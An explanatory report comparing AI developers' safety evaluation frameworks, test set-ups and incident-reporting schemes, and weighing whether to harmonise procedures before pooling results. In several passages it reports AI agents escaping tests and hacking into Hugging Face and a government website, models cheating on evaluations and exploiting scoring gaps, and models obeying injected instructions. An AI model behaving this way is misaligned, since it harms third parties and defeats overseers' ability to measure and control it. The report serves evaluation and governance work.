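# Should AI developers agree common safety evaluation and incident procedures before pooling them?

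## What would developers harmonise, and what would they then share?

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous behaviour and record what goes wrong in testing and in use. Each company has largely built its own procedures, so two developers can test for the same danger in different ways and describe the same kind of failure in different terms. Harmonisation means making the procedures compatible enough that people can use the results together, though the procedures need not be identical. Pooling means putting tests, results or incident reports into infrastructure that several developers or regulators use. Developers could do either without the other, for example by agreeing on a test but keeping their scores private, or by putting scores from different tests into one database.

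### Testing and its terms

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, behaves unsafely, or has effective safeguards. In one test, an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network from a fixed entry point, and the testers record how far it gets. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats scores from this test as the best public proxy for hacking ability, but not as a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. Developers usually run a variety of evaluations and then analyse the results, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers.

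The test set-up is everything around the model in an evaluation: prompts, tools, the software that runs it, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on one attempt in ten. A tester who allows a single attempt will usually report a failure, while one who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report a pass for the same model about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Some settings are harder to see. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Outputs also vary between runs even when the randomness setting is zero.

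A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold is software that lets the model act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. In a network attack, the scaffold might run each command the model writes, return the output, and keep a list of the machines already explored.

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. They might reword an instruction that the model keeps misreading, give it a command line, or generate several answers and keep the best. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, compares the possible gains to those from five to twenty times more training compute. It also acknowledges that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models, so a low score may reflect either a weak model or too little effort by the testers. Too much tuning inflates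 scores, because testers can fit their prompts to the questions they will report on. NAAIMES therefore advises them to split the questions into separate sets, with two to five questions for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

A threshold is a level of capability or harm at which a developer or a law requires some action. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 placed a model at its "High" level for cyber risk if, among other things, it could automate complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets". To decide whether a model has reached that level, somebody has to judge whether the simulated network used in a test resembles a reasonably hardened target, so the test score alone is not enough.

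An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a safety limit, but the exact definition varies between rules. In May 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, adopted a wide definition that covers any event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists harms ranging from disruption of critical infrastructure to breaches of intellectual property rights. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is much narrower. According to a California State Assembly analysis, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a "critical safety incident" under the law if it results in death or bodily injury. Some real events count as incidents under one definition but not another. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For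 Frontier AI* (2026) describes a case in which an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website. Whether this case belongs in a given register depends on whether unauthorised entry counts as a harm in itself under that register's definition.

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If an agent finds a way out of its test environment and a tester closes the gap before the agent uses it, there may be no harm to report, but another developer with a similar environment would still want to know about the gap.

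### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief published by the Frontier Model Forum in May 2026, separates three activities that people often confuse. Suppose an agent gets out of a test and into another company's computers. Incident response is the work of containing the harm. The developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff cut off the agent's access and help with repairs, in real time and with incomplete facts. Incident reporting is the formal, one-way notice that the developer sends to a public authority, within a set period, because the event meets a set definition. Information sharing is continuous and goes in several directions. Developers, researchers and governments exchange what they know about weak test environments or new attacks, whether or not an incident has occurred.

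A procedure designed for one of these tasks fits the others poorly. If a contribution to a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will contribute less. If lawmakers widen the reporting duty to cover every near miss, the authority receives so many notices that the serious ones are hard to find. Response must be fast, but a useful report often needs a finding about causes. A deadline that assumes the investigation is complete therefore leads to unreliable reports or imposes an unrealistic burden. A reporting duty also doesn't supply the people and plans needed to contain an incident.

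The Forum's members are among the companies that reporting laws would bind, and narrow duties combined with voluntary sharing would suit them. This is a reason to be careful about where the Forum would draw the line between the two, but reporting and sharing do need different amounts of harmonisation. An authority that compares incident counts across developers needs them all to use the same definition, or a careful reporter will look more dangerous than a lax one. An engineer who receives a warning about a flaw in a test environment can act on it whatever the sender's company calls the event.

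### From a common format to an identical procedure

Agreement can go to very different depths. The table applies each degree to two developers who run their own network-attack tests.

| Degree of harmonisation | What the parties agree | What happens to the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Common format | How to record results or incidents | Both developers state the tools, attempts and scoring they used; the tests stay different |
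| Crosswalk | How one scheme's categories translate into another's | A reader can look up which level at one developer corresponds to "High" at the other |
| Mutual recognition | To accept each other's results | A regulator that accepts one test accepts the other and does not repeat it |
| Common minimum | A core that everyone carries out | Both run the same core attack under the same conditions, and each adds tests of its own |
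| Identical procedure | The whole procedure | Both run one test with one set-up |

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out a common format of 29 criteria for describing an incident, and leaves countries free to tailor their responses to their own policies and laws. Even agreeing on a format takes negotiation. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recounts a 2025 meeting in San Diego where members of the international network agreed that report templates help to make evaluations transparent, but could not agree on how flexible the templates should be.

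A crosswalk sounds like clerical work, but the schemes may measure different things. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's cyber threshold described what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depended on how much additional harm would follow. The same model could cross OpenAI's line without crossing Google DeepMind's. To translate between them, they convert both into expected annual harm, which for each route of attack is

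E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from one success. The harm that AI adds is this quantity with AI minus the same quantity without it, summed over all the routes. The exercise turned up gaps as well as matches. OpenAI's higher "Critical" level had no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and for biological weapons the evidence was too thin to support any figure. Many of the inputs for cyber risk are their own illustrative estimates, so the work is a better guide to what a translation requires than to where the lines fall.

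Mutual recognition leaves every test as it is but requires trust, because a regulator gives up the right to insist on its own procedure. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an Australian parliamentary committee has suggested a similar arrangement, in which laboratories that train models abroad could meet Australian requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. Anterola and colleagues prefer a common minimum that every company accepts and measures in the same way, though each may set stricter limits for itself. The US standards agency NIST has gone furthest towards an identical procedure, with a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will begin with models that handle images as well as text.

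Developers need not harmonise every part of the procedure to the same degree. NAAIMES recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders in every comparison, but holding prompts and settings constant for some purposes and adapting them to each model for others. Testing a model with a prompt that works badly on it reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

### What could go into the pool

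Developers could share test suites and the computers that run them. Evaluators already have common software packages, such as Inspect and Moonshot, for putting questions to models and logging the answers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recounts how, in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's public models. They did so without first building a common test, but only two companies had to coordinate. Complete openness about tests would be unwise. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the case made by Canada's safety institute for being open about methods but withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical and biological hazards. Publishing this material could help someone to misuse it, and the questions could leak into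 the training data of later models.

A result database would hold scores from many evaluations. Scores alone would be of little use after a year or two, when few people remember how the testers obtained them. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full logs along with the model version, the hosting company, the version of the test code and all relevant settings. Without these, users of the database could not tell which scores can be compared.

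Incident registers already exist. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor tracks events that the media have reported, so it misses whatever a company kept quiet. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, an open-source system that instead helps independent researchers send reports of flaws and incidents to the people who can fix them.

A confidential exchange suits information that companies would not publish. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share such information, and the pilot covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies may share only information about vulnerabilities, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the first year led to concrete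 improvements at member companies but does not name any. In August 2026, contributors from Cisco, Nvidia, Hugging Face and other companies proposed a wider exchange in The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which would collect near misses as well as incidents.

Developers could also share outside evaluators. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated with one developer at a time, and regulators rarely see the terms on scope, access and publication. Evaluators now have their own forum and an initial statement of standards. An evaluator who works for several developers may carry methods from one to the next, making the developers' procedures more alike without a formal agreement.

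### Why the order matters now

The question became pressing in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of tests and, in the worst case, OpenAI's agents hacked into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Leading developers have also accepted outside auditors in an accord with the White House, which has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire some (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest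 AI bills yet*, 2026). The standards body and the audits are being arranged before there are agreed procedures for them to use. In January NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge". In September Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told CNN that the companies had no consensus on standards (interview carried by Scripps News).

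The case for harmonising first is that data produced by different methods can mislead without looking wrong. Two developers may both report that their model gives an attacker little help, even though one assumed novices and the other specialists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that different assumptions about the attacker make results incomparable in ways that are not always visible. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found that attempt budgets, graders and reporting conventions also differ. Readers would be more inclined to compare such results in a shared database than in separate reports.

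One argument for pooling first is that a flaw known to one developer can remain open at another while a committee settles its definitions. Some differences between procedures may also become apparent only when people try to combine the results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore recommends starting with exchanges of method and joint evaluations and improving comparability step by step. Early agreement could also produce a procedure that is too rigid for some organisations and too weak for others, because they worry about different attackers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the norms taking shape now will be difficult to revise once a major incident forces decisions under pressure. Those who want agreement first see this as a reason to settle the procedures before incompatible habits become entrenched, while their opponents fear being stuck with a poor compromise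 written before anyone had enough shared data to improve it.

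## How do developers' evaluation procedures differ, and how much does this change the results?

The same model can score differently under different test set-ups. Even when two developers obtain the same score, they may disagree about what it obliges them to do, because each follows its own safety framework. A safety framework is a published document that sets out which dangers the company tests for, where its thresholds lie and how it will respond when a model crosses one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, compares twelve of these frameworks. All twelve provide for safeguards on release and some form of accountability, but only nine contain capability thresholds, and only seven commit the developer to testing in a way that does not underestimate the model's capabilities.

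### Where developers draw the line on cyberattacks

Cyberattack capability is a useful case for comparing procedures because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all address it, and because one company's model crossed that company's highest threshold for it in 2026.

| Developer | What puts a model over the line | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | What the model can do with suitable tools | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
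| Google DeepMind | Whether the help it gives attackers adds expected harm on a severe scale | Tighter security for the model's weights, and a safety case before external release |
| Meta | How much it contributes to an attack scenario that could end in catastrophe | Measures that Meta lists for each level of risk |
| xAI | Benchmark results, including how often the model answers forbidden requests | No release while the model exceeds the limit |
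| Anthropic | Tiers in a separate compliance framework; the main policy has no cyber threshold | Mitigations described in the compliance framework |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at the Critical level for cyberattacks can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

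OpenAI's first Critical rating took several weeks and a good deal of judgement. On 7 August, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessment, the company announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra met the threshold. The rating changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it, and two days later OpenAI released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (*Safety overview*, 2026).

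Google DeepMind and Meta focus more on uplift, the difference a model makes to an attacker. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold at enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta's previous framework, which METR quotes, required the model to "uniquely enable" the scenario. The new wording is broader, since a model that makes an attack much easier could count even if the attackers had other ways of carrying it out.

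Any measure of uplift also needs a baseline, and developers choose different ones. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's High level compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. For novel weapons of these kinds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. A developer that used last month's public models as its baseline would find much less uplift in the same new model, and even less each time a competitor released another.

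xAI relies more on benchmark numbers than most of the others. Its framework of August 2025 made release conditional on the model answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. This limit tests the model's safeguards, while OpenAI's Critical level concerns its abilities. A very capable model that reliably refused to help attackers would stay within xAI's limit and could still be Critical at OpenAI.

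Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None concerns cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published to meet California's SB 53. That framework sorts capabilities into tiers, as Anthropic explained shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, in addition to the levels in the company's better-known Preparedness Framework. Anyone translating between companies' frameworks must therefore decide which of each company's documents to use, and a regulator might choose differently from a researcher.

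The companies are close on some points. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among the association's members on core cyber thresholds, but it also describes such thresholds as inherently difficult to set, because people keep finding and patching flaws, and a capability that looks advanced today may soon be common defensive practice. The same skill is also often useful to both attackers and defenders.

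### When developers test, and who decides

Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, although it may make an exception for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. It checks later versions for material gains in capability after further training, and repeats the full assessment only if the gains could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It sets alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next full assessment. If a model reaches a threshold but still seems far from that level, Google DeepMind may move the threshold.

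OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it moves to outside users, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whatever its release schedule. Between reports, it must separately analyse a newly released model if the model is significantly more capable in certain areas. Cyberattacks are not among these areas, but Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still gives results from cyber evaluations including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and ExploitGym. xAI's framework is one of three in which METR found no commitment on when or how often to test.

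A strict timetable can lead to rushed evaluations. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit because its staff wanted to improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing the work (Anthropic, 2026). This may well have improved the tests, but it also allowed more time between them.

Developers also require safeguards at different stages. Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards for a model over its cyber threshold only when it releases the model externally, although its separate misalignment rules cover high-risk internal use. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development. This difference could matter a great deal, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation.

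All five companies judge their own models. OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve it. Outside reviewers may see nearly complete versions of Anthropic's risk reports and publish their disagreements, but have no veto. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but calls its new governance section thin.

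These documents also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices in late September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Companies that wait for their frameworks to converge before pooling results could wait a long time.

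### How far the set-up moves a score

The most useful public measurements of how set-up affects results come from ordinary benchmarks rather than cyberattack tests. In a newsletter post, the research organisation Epoch AI examined GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Although this is about as simple as an evaluation gets, the four software packages that Epoch AI compared handled it differently. Only some prompted the model to think step by step, and their default temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the model's answers, ranged from 0 to 1.

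Epoch AI then ran one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 of the test's 198 questions, which was not statistically significant. Scores varied over a similar range even when the testers changed nothing. If each question counts as an independent trial, two scores near 77% must differ by about eight points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a six-point gap is little evidence of a real difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that prompts matter for modern models on simple tests.

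Results on agent tasks are more sensitive to the set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential part of the benchmark set-up, especially for weaker models. Weaker models may depend on it for things that stronger ones can do alone. Tests of hacking ability are also mostly agent tasks, so these figures are probably a better guide to them than the science-question results are, but the exact percentages come from coding and can't be assumed to hold for cyberattacks.

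The number of attempts allowed per task can change which model scores higher. Suppose that model A always solves half of the tasks in a test and never solves the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, A scores 50% and B about 20%. With ten independent attempts, and at least one success needed to solve a task, A still scores 50% but B scores about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Both results are valid, but a single attempt better represents an attacker whom defenders would detect after one failure, while ten better represent one who can keep trying unnoticed. Developers could reasonably choose different numbers of attempts if they have different attackers in mind.

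Computing budgets have a similar effect, because a model that reaches its limit halfway through an answer usually fails. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needed more than 32,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) for a proper test on the science questions. Some hosting companies allowed fewer, so Epoch AI left them out of that evaluation.

Scoring is another source of disagreement. Multiple-choice tests need a program that recognises the model's answer in whatever form it appears, and many open-ended tests use another language model as the grader. The choice of grader can noticeably change the result. Leaving out tasks can change it too. OpenAI once reported results on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from about 67% to 71%, depending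 on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

The software interface or hosting company used to run a model can change its score. On tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and a widely used generic one. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosting companies, and scores differed for every model it tried. Some hosts cut answers short, and others rejected requests because there were too many. One host never received the instruction that set how long the model should reason, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance, and a tester who did not notice the fault would conclude that extra reasoning made no difference.

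In its experiment, Epoch AI counted a request as a failed answer if it still produced an error after three retries. Under this rule, a model that would otherwise score 80% scores 72% if one request in ten is lost. Epoch AI normally removes such errors before publishing benchmark results, so the experiment exaggerates their effect on careful work. Developers are also less exposed to hosting problems because they can run their own models directly. Outside evaluators and government institutes, who might be expected to check the developers' figures, often cannot run the models themselves.

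The best scaffold can depend on the purpose of the test. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models but a leading commercial product for finding out how much a model can do. Most danger thresholds concern a model's best performance. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. If another developer had copied those evaluations exactly, the two sets of results would have been comparable, but both might have been too low.

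### What joint tests have found

In November 2024, the international network of AI safety institutes ran a pilot joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when it should have relied on a supplied text. The pilot was mainly meant to prepare for larger exercises.

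The next exercise, whose results appeared in June 2025, covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to bypass its safeguards. Both human annotators and a language model graded the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the automated grader's reliability also varied by language. The participants concluded that they needed to account for local culture in translations, test the automated grader's instructions more thoroughly, and give human annotators clearer guidelines.

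A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led on cybersecurity. The participants ran tasks from public benchmarks on both open and closed models. They mainly wanted to study problems of method and did not set out to rank the models.

These exercises are some evidence for testing together before all the rules are final. The institutes found weaknesses in their annotation guidelines by using them across ten languages, and a drafting committee might well have missed those weaknesses. The exercises are less useful for measuring how much laboratories differ. For example, different people graded different languages, so a gap between two languages may reflect the graders as well as the model.

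OpenAI and Anthropic used a different design when they tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so that these would not interfere with the tests. The tests mostly examined behaviour, such as how the models handled conflicting instructions, whether they resisted jailbreaks and whether they would help with misuse.

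Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

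Whether the Claude models did better or worse on those factual questions depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a hypothetical cautious model answers 30 and gets 20 right, while a bold one answers 95 and gets 55 right. The bold model does better on the share of all questions answered correctly (55% against 20%), but the cautious model does better on the share answered wrongly (10% against 40%). A database that recorded only "factual accuracy" for each model would not show which rule was used.

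OpenAI cautioned that the exercise was not an exact like-for-like comparison, because each company had different access to the other's models and knew its own much better. Each company also brought its own tests, so a difference between their findings could come from the tests or from the people running them. To separate these causes, both companies would have to run the same test on the same model, preferably several times each. The cross-tests were still worth doing, since each company learned how its models behaved in situations its own staff had not designed.

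### How far apart two results must be

In measurement science, repeatability is the agreement between results when one laboratory repeats a test with the same set-up, and reproducibility is the agreement between results from different laboratories. A laboratory here is any organisation that runs the test, including a developer, a government institute or an independent evaluator.

Let s_r be the spread of repeated runs in one laboratory, and s_L the spread due to differences between laboratories. Spread here means the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. If the two sources of variation are independent, their squares add up to the square of the total spread between single results from different laboratories, s_R:

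s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

In a hypothetical example, scores on a network-attack test have a spread of 2 points across repeated runs and 5 points across laboratories that use their own scaffolds and scoring rules. The total spread is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4 points.

Now one laboratory tests model A and another tests model B, once each. Both results are uncertain, so the difference between them has a spread √2 times as large. For normally distributed errors, 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 times their spread. The smallest difference that the readers can distinguish from chance at the 95% level is therefore

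1.96 × √2 × √(s_r² + s_L²)

which in this case is about 15 points. If A scores 62 and B scores 50, a reader cannot safely conclude that A is the better hacker. If a shared set-up reduced the spread between laboratories from 5 points to 1, a difference of about 6 points would be enough, and the same two scores would support the conclusion.

Running the test more often is a poor substitute for a common procedure. Averaging n runs from one laboratory divides the within-laboratory variance, s_r², by n, but leaves the between-laboratory variance, s_L², unchanged because the laboratory's peculiarities affect every run.

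| Spread between laboratories | Difference needed with one run each | Difference needed with the average of ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 15 points | about 14 points |
| 1 point | about 6 points | about 3 points |

When laboratories use widely differing set-ups, nine extra runs reduce the score difference needed for a reliable comparison by only one point. With a common set-up, the same nine runs halve it. This is a strong practical argument for agreeing on the set-up before paying for many repetitions of expensive agent tests.

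Another option is for one laboratory to test both models. If its particular methods raise or lower both scores equally, the effects cancel out, and single runs need to differ by only about 5.5 points. But the effects may not be equal. In Epoch AI's figures, changing scaffolds made a difference of up to 11% for one model and 15% for another, so a laboratory's preferred scaffold could easily help one model more than the other.

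Measuring the true spreads for dangerous-capability tests would require an experiment in which several laboratories each test the same unchanged model several times. The squared spread of the laboratories' averages should equal s_L² + s_r²/n, where s_L is the spread between laboratories, s_r is the spread between runs and n is the number of runs per laboratory. The organisers can then work out s_L. For example, if each laboratory did four runs, the run spread was 2 points and the laboratory averages had a spread of 5.1 points, s_L would be about 5 points (5.1² − 2²/4 ≈ 25, or 5²). Two or three laboratories would give only a very rough estimate, so the experiment needs a fairly large group.

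### What a shared set-up removes

If laboratories run the same code with the same prompts, tools, scaffold, attempt limits, computing budget and scoring rules, differences caused by those choices should largely disappear. A common rule for errors would stop one laboratory from counting a lost connection as a failure while another repeats the question. Differences caused by hosting would disappear only if all laboratories used the same host or first checked that their hosts gave matching results. Human graders would still need training on the same examples, as the exercise in ten languages suggests.

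If laboratories used a shared set-up, their results would still vary randomly between runs, though averaging can reduce this. Any error in the set-up would also remain. Suppose the common scaffold suits one model badly and lowers its score by eight points in every laboratory. The laboratories' results would agree closely, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. A laboratory that used a different scaffold might have noticed it.

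A shared set-up also does not change the companies' frameworks. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran the same cyberattack test on Astra and got the same score, each would still have to apply its own threshold. They could pool the score without agreeing on a threshold, as long as they did not also pool the label "dangerous" as if both defined it the same way.

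## Which differences remain because the models are built differently?

Even if every laboratory used the same test set-up, some results would be hard to compare because the models themselves differ. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to set common limits on development. Perplexity is among the simplest measurements, with no scaffold, grader or repeated attempts for developers to disagree about. But raw scores from two developers would often not be comparable, because their models split text into different pieces.

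### Four things people call architecture

People often attribute such differences to "architecture", but they use the word for four separate things. In the strict sense, architecture is the design a developer fixes before training a model. It includes the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the calculation the network performs for each token, and the kinds of input the model accepts. A text-only model cannot take a test that relies on screenshots, whatever procedures testers agree on.

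Two models of the same design can behave very differently after training. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the British AI Security Institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating, defined as breaking a stated rule or going outside the bounds of the task. Stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones. The institute thinks cheating depends more on how a developer trained and aligned its model than on capability.

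Product design is what the developer adds around the trained model: tools, filters that block dangerous requests, and sometimes a team of agents that divide the work. Testers can remove these to study the model alone, but then they are not testing what customers use. If they keep a team of ten agents, a budget of one million tokens is ambiguous because it could mean a million in total or a million each. Some tests also matter more for some products than for others. *How we measure alignment* explains that OpenAI checks whether its agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. This is a smaller worry when an agent works alone.

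The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run and alter the model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and sells use of the model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives results from common tests that the start-up Gray Swan ran on both kinds. In 25 scenarios, Gray Swan measured how often models exploited gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%), did so even more often. Training is therefore a more likely explanation for the differences than openness.

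Gray Swan also tested whether models obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and found that open models were generally more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against one Nvidia model and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A developer can run a closed model behind filters that do not come with a downloaded open model, so these rates alone do not show whether better training or better filters explain the difference.

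### A common limit based on prediction

A language model works by giving every possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, a tester feeds the model a text that it has not seen before and notes the probability p that it gave to each token that really came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to this power. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

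OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics in models below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of only 2.1. The figures are probably low partly because code is repetitive.

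Pachocki expects more new capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for his proposal, because a hacking or biology test can only detect a danger that somebody has thought of. A limit on perplexity would apply before anyone knew what a better predictor could do. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* quotes him as wanting "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named no first limit and no date.

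### Correcting for the tokenizer

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how much text each token holds. A long token is harder to predict than a short one, just as the next word is harder to guess than the next letter. Testers can correct for this by dividing a model's total prediction loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. A letter of plain English text takes up one byte.

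bits per byte = log₂(perplexity) ÷ bytes per token

The logarithm gives the average number of bits needed to identify each token. Dividing by the token's length in bytes gives bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. The table shows this calculation for two hypothetical models and a passage of 1,200 bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8 | 6 |
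| Bits per token | 3 | about 2.58 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Tokens in the passage | 300 | 400 |
| Bits for the whole passage | 900 | about 1,034 |
| Bits per byte | 0.75 | about 0.86 |

Model B has a lower perplexity than Model A but needs about 15% more bits for the same passage, so it is the worse predictor. A rule against models with a perplexity below 7 would block B and allow A.

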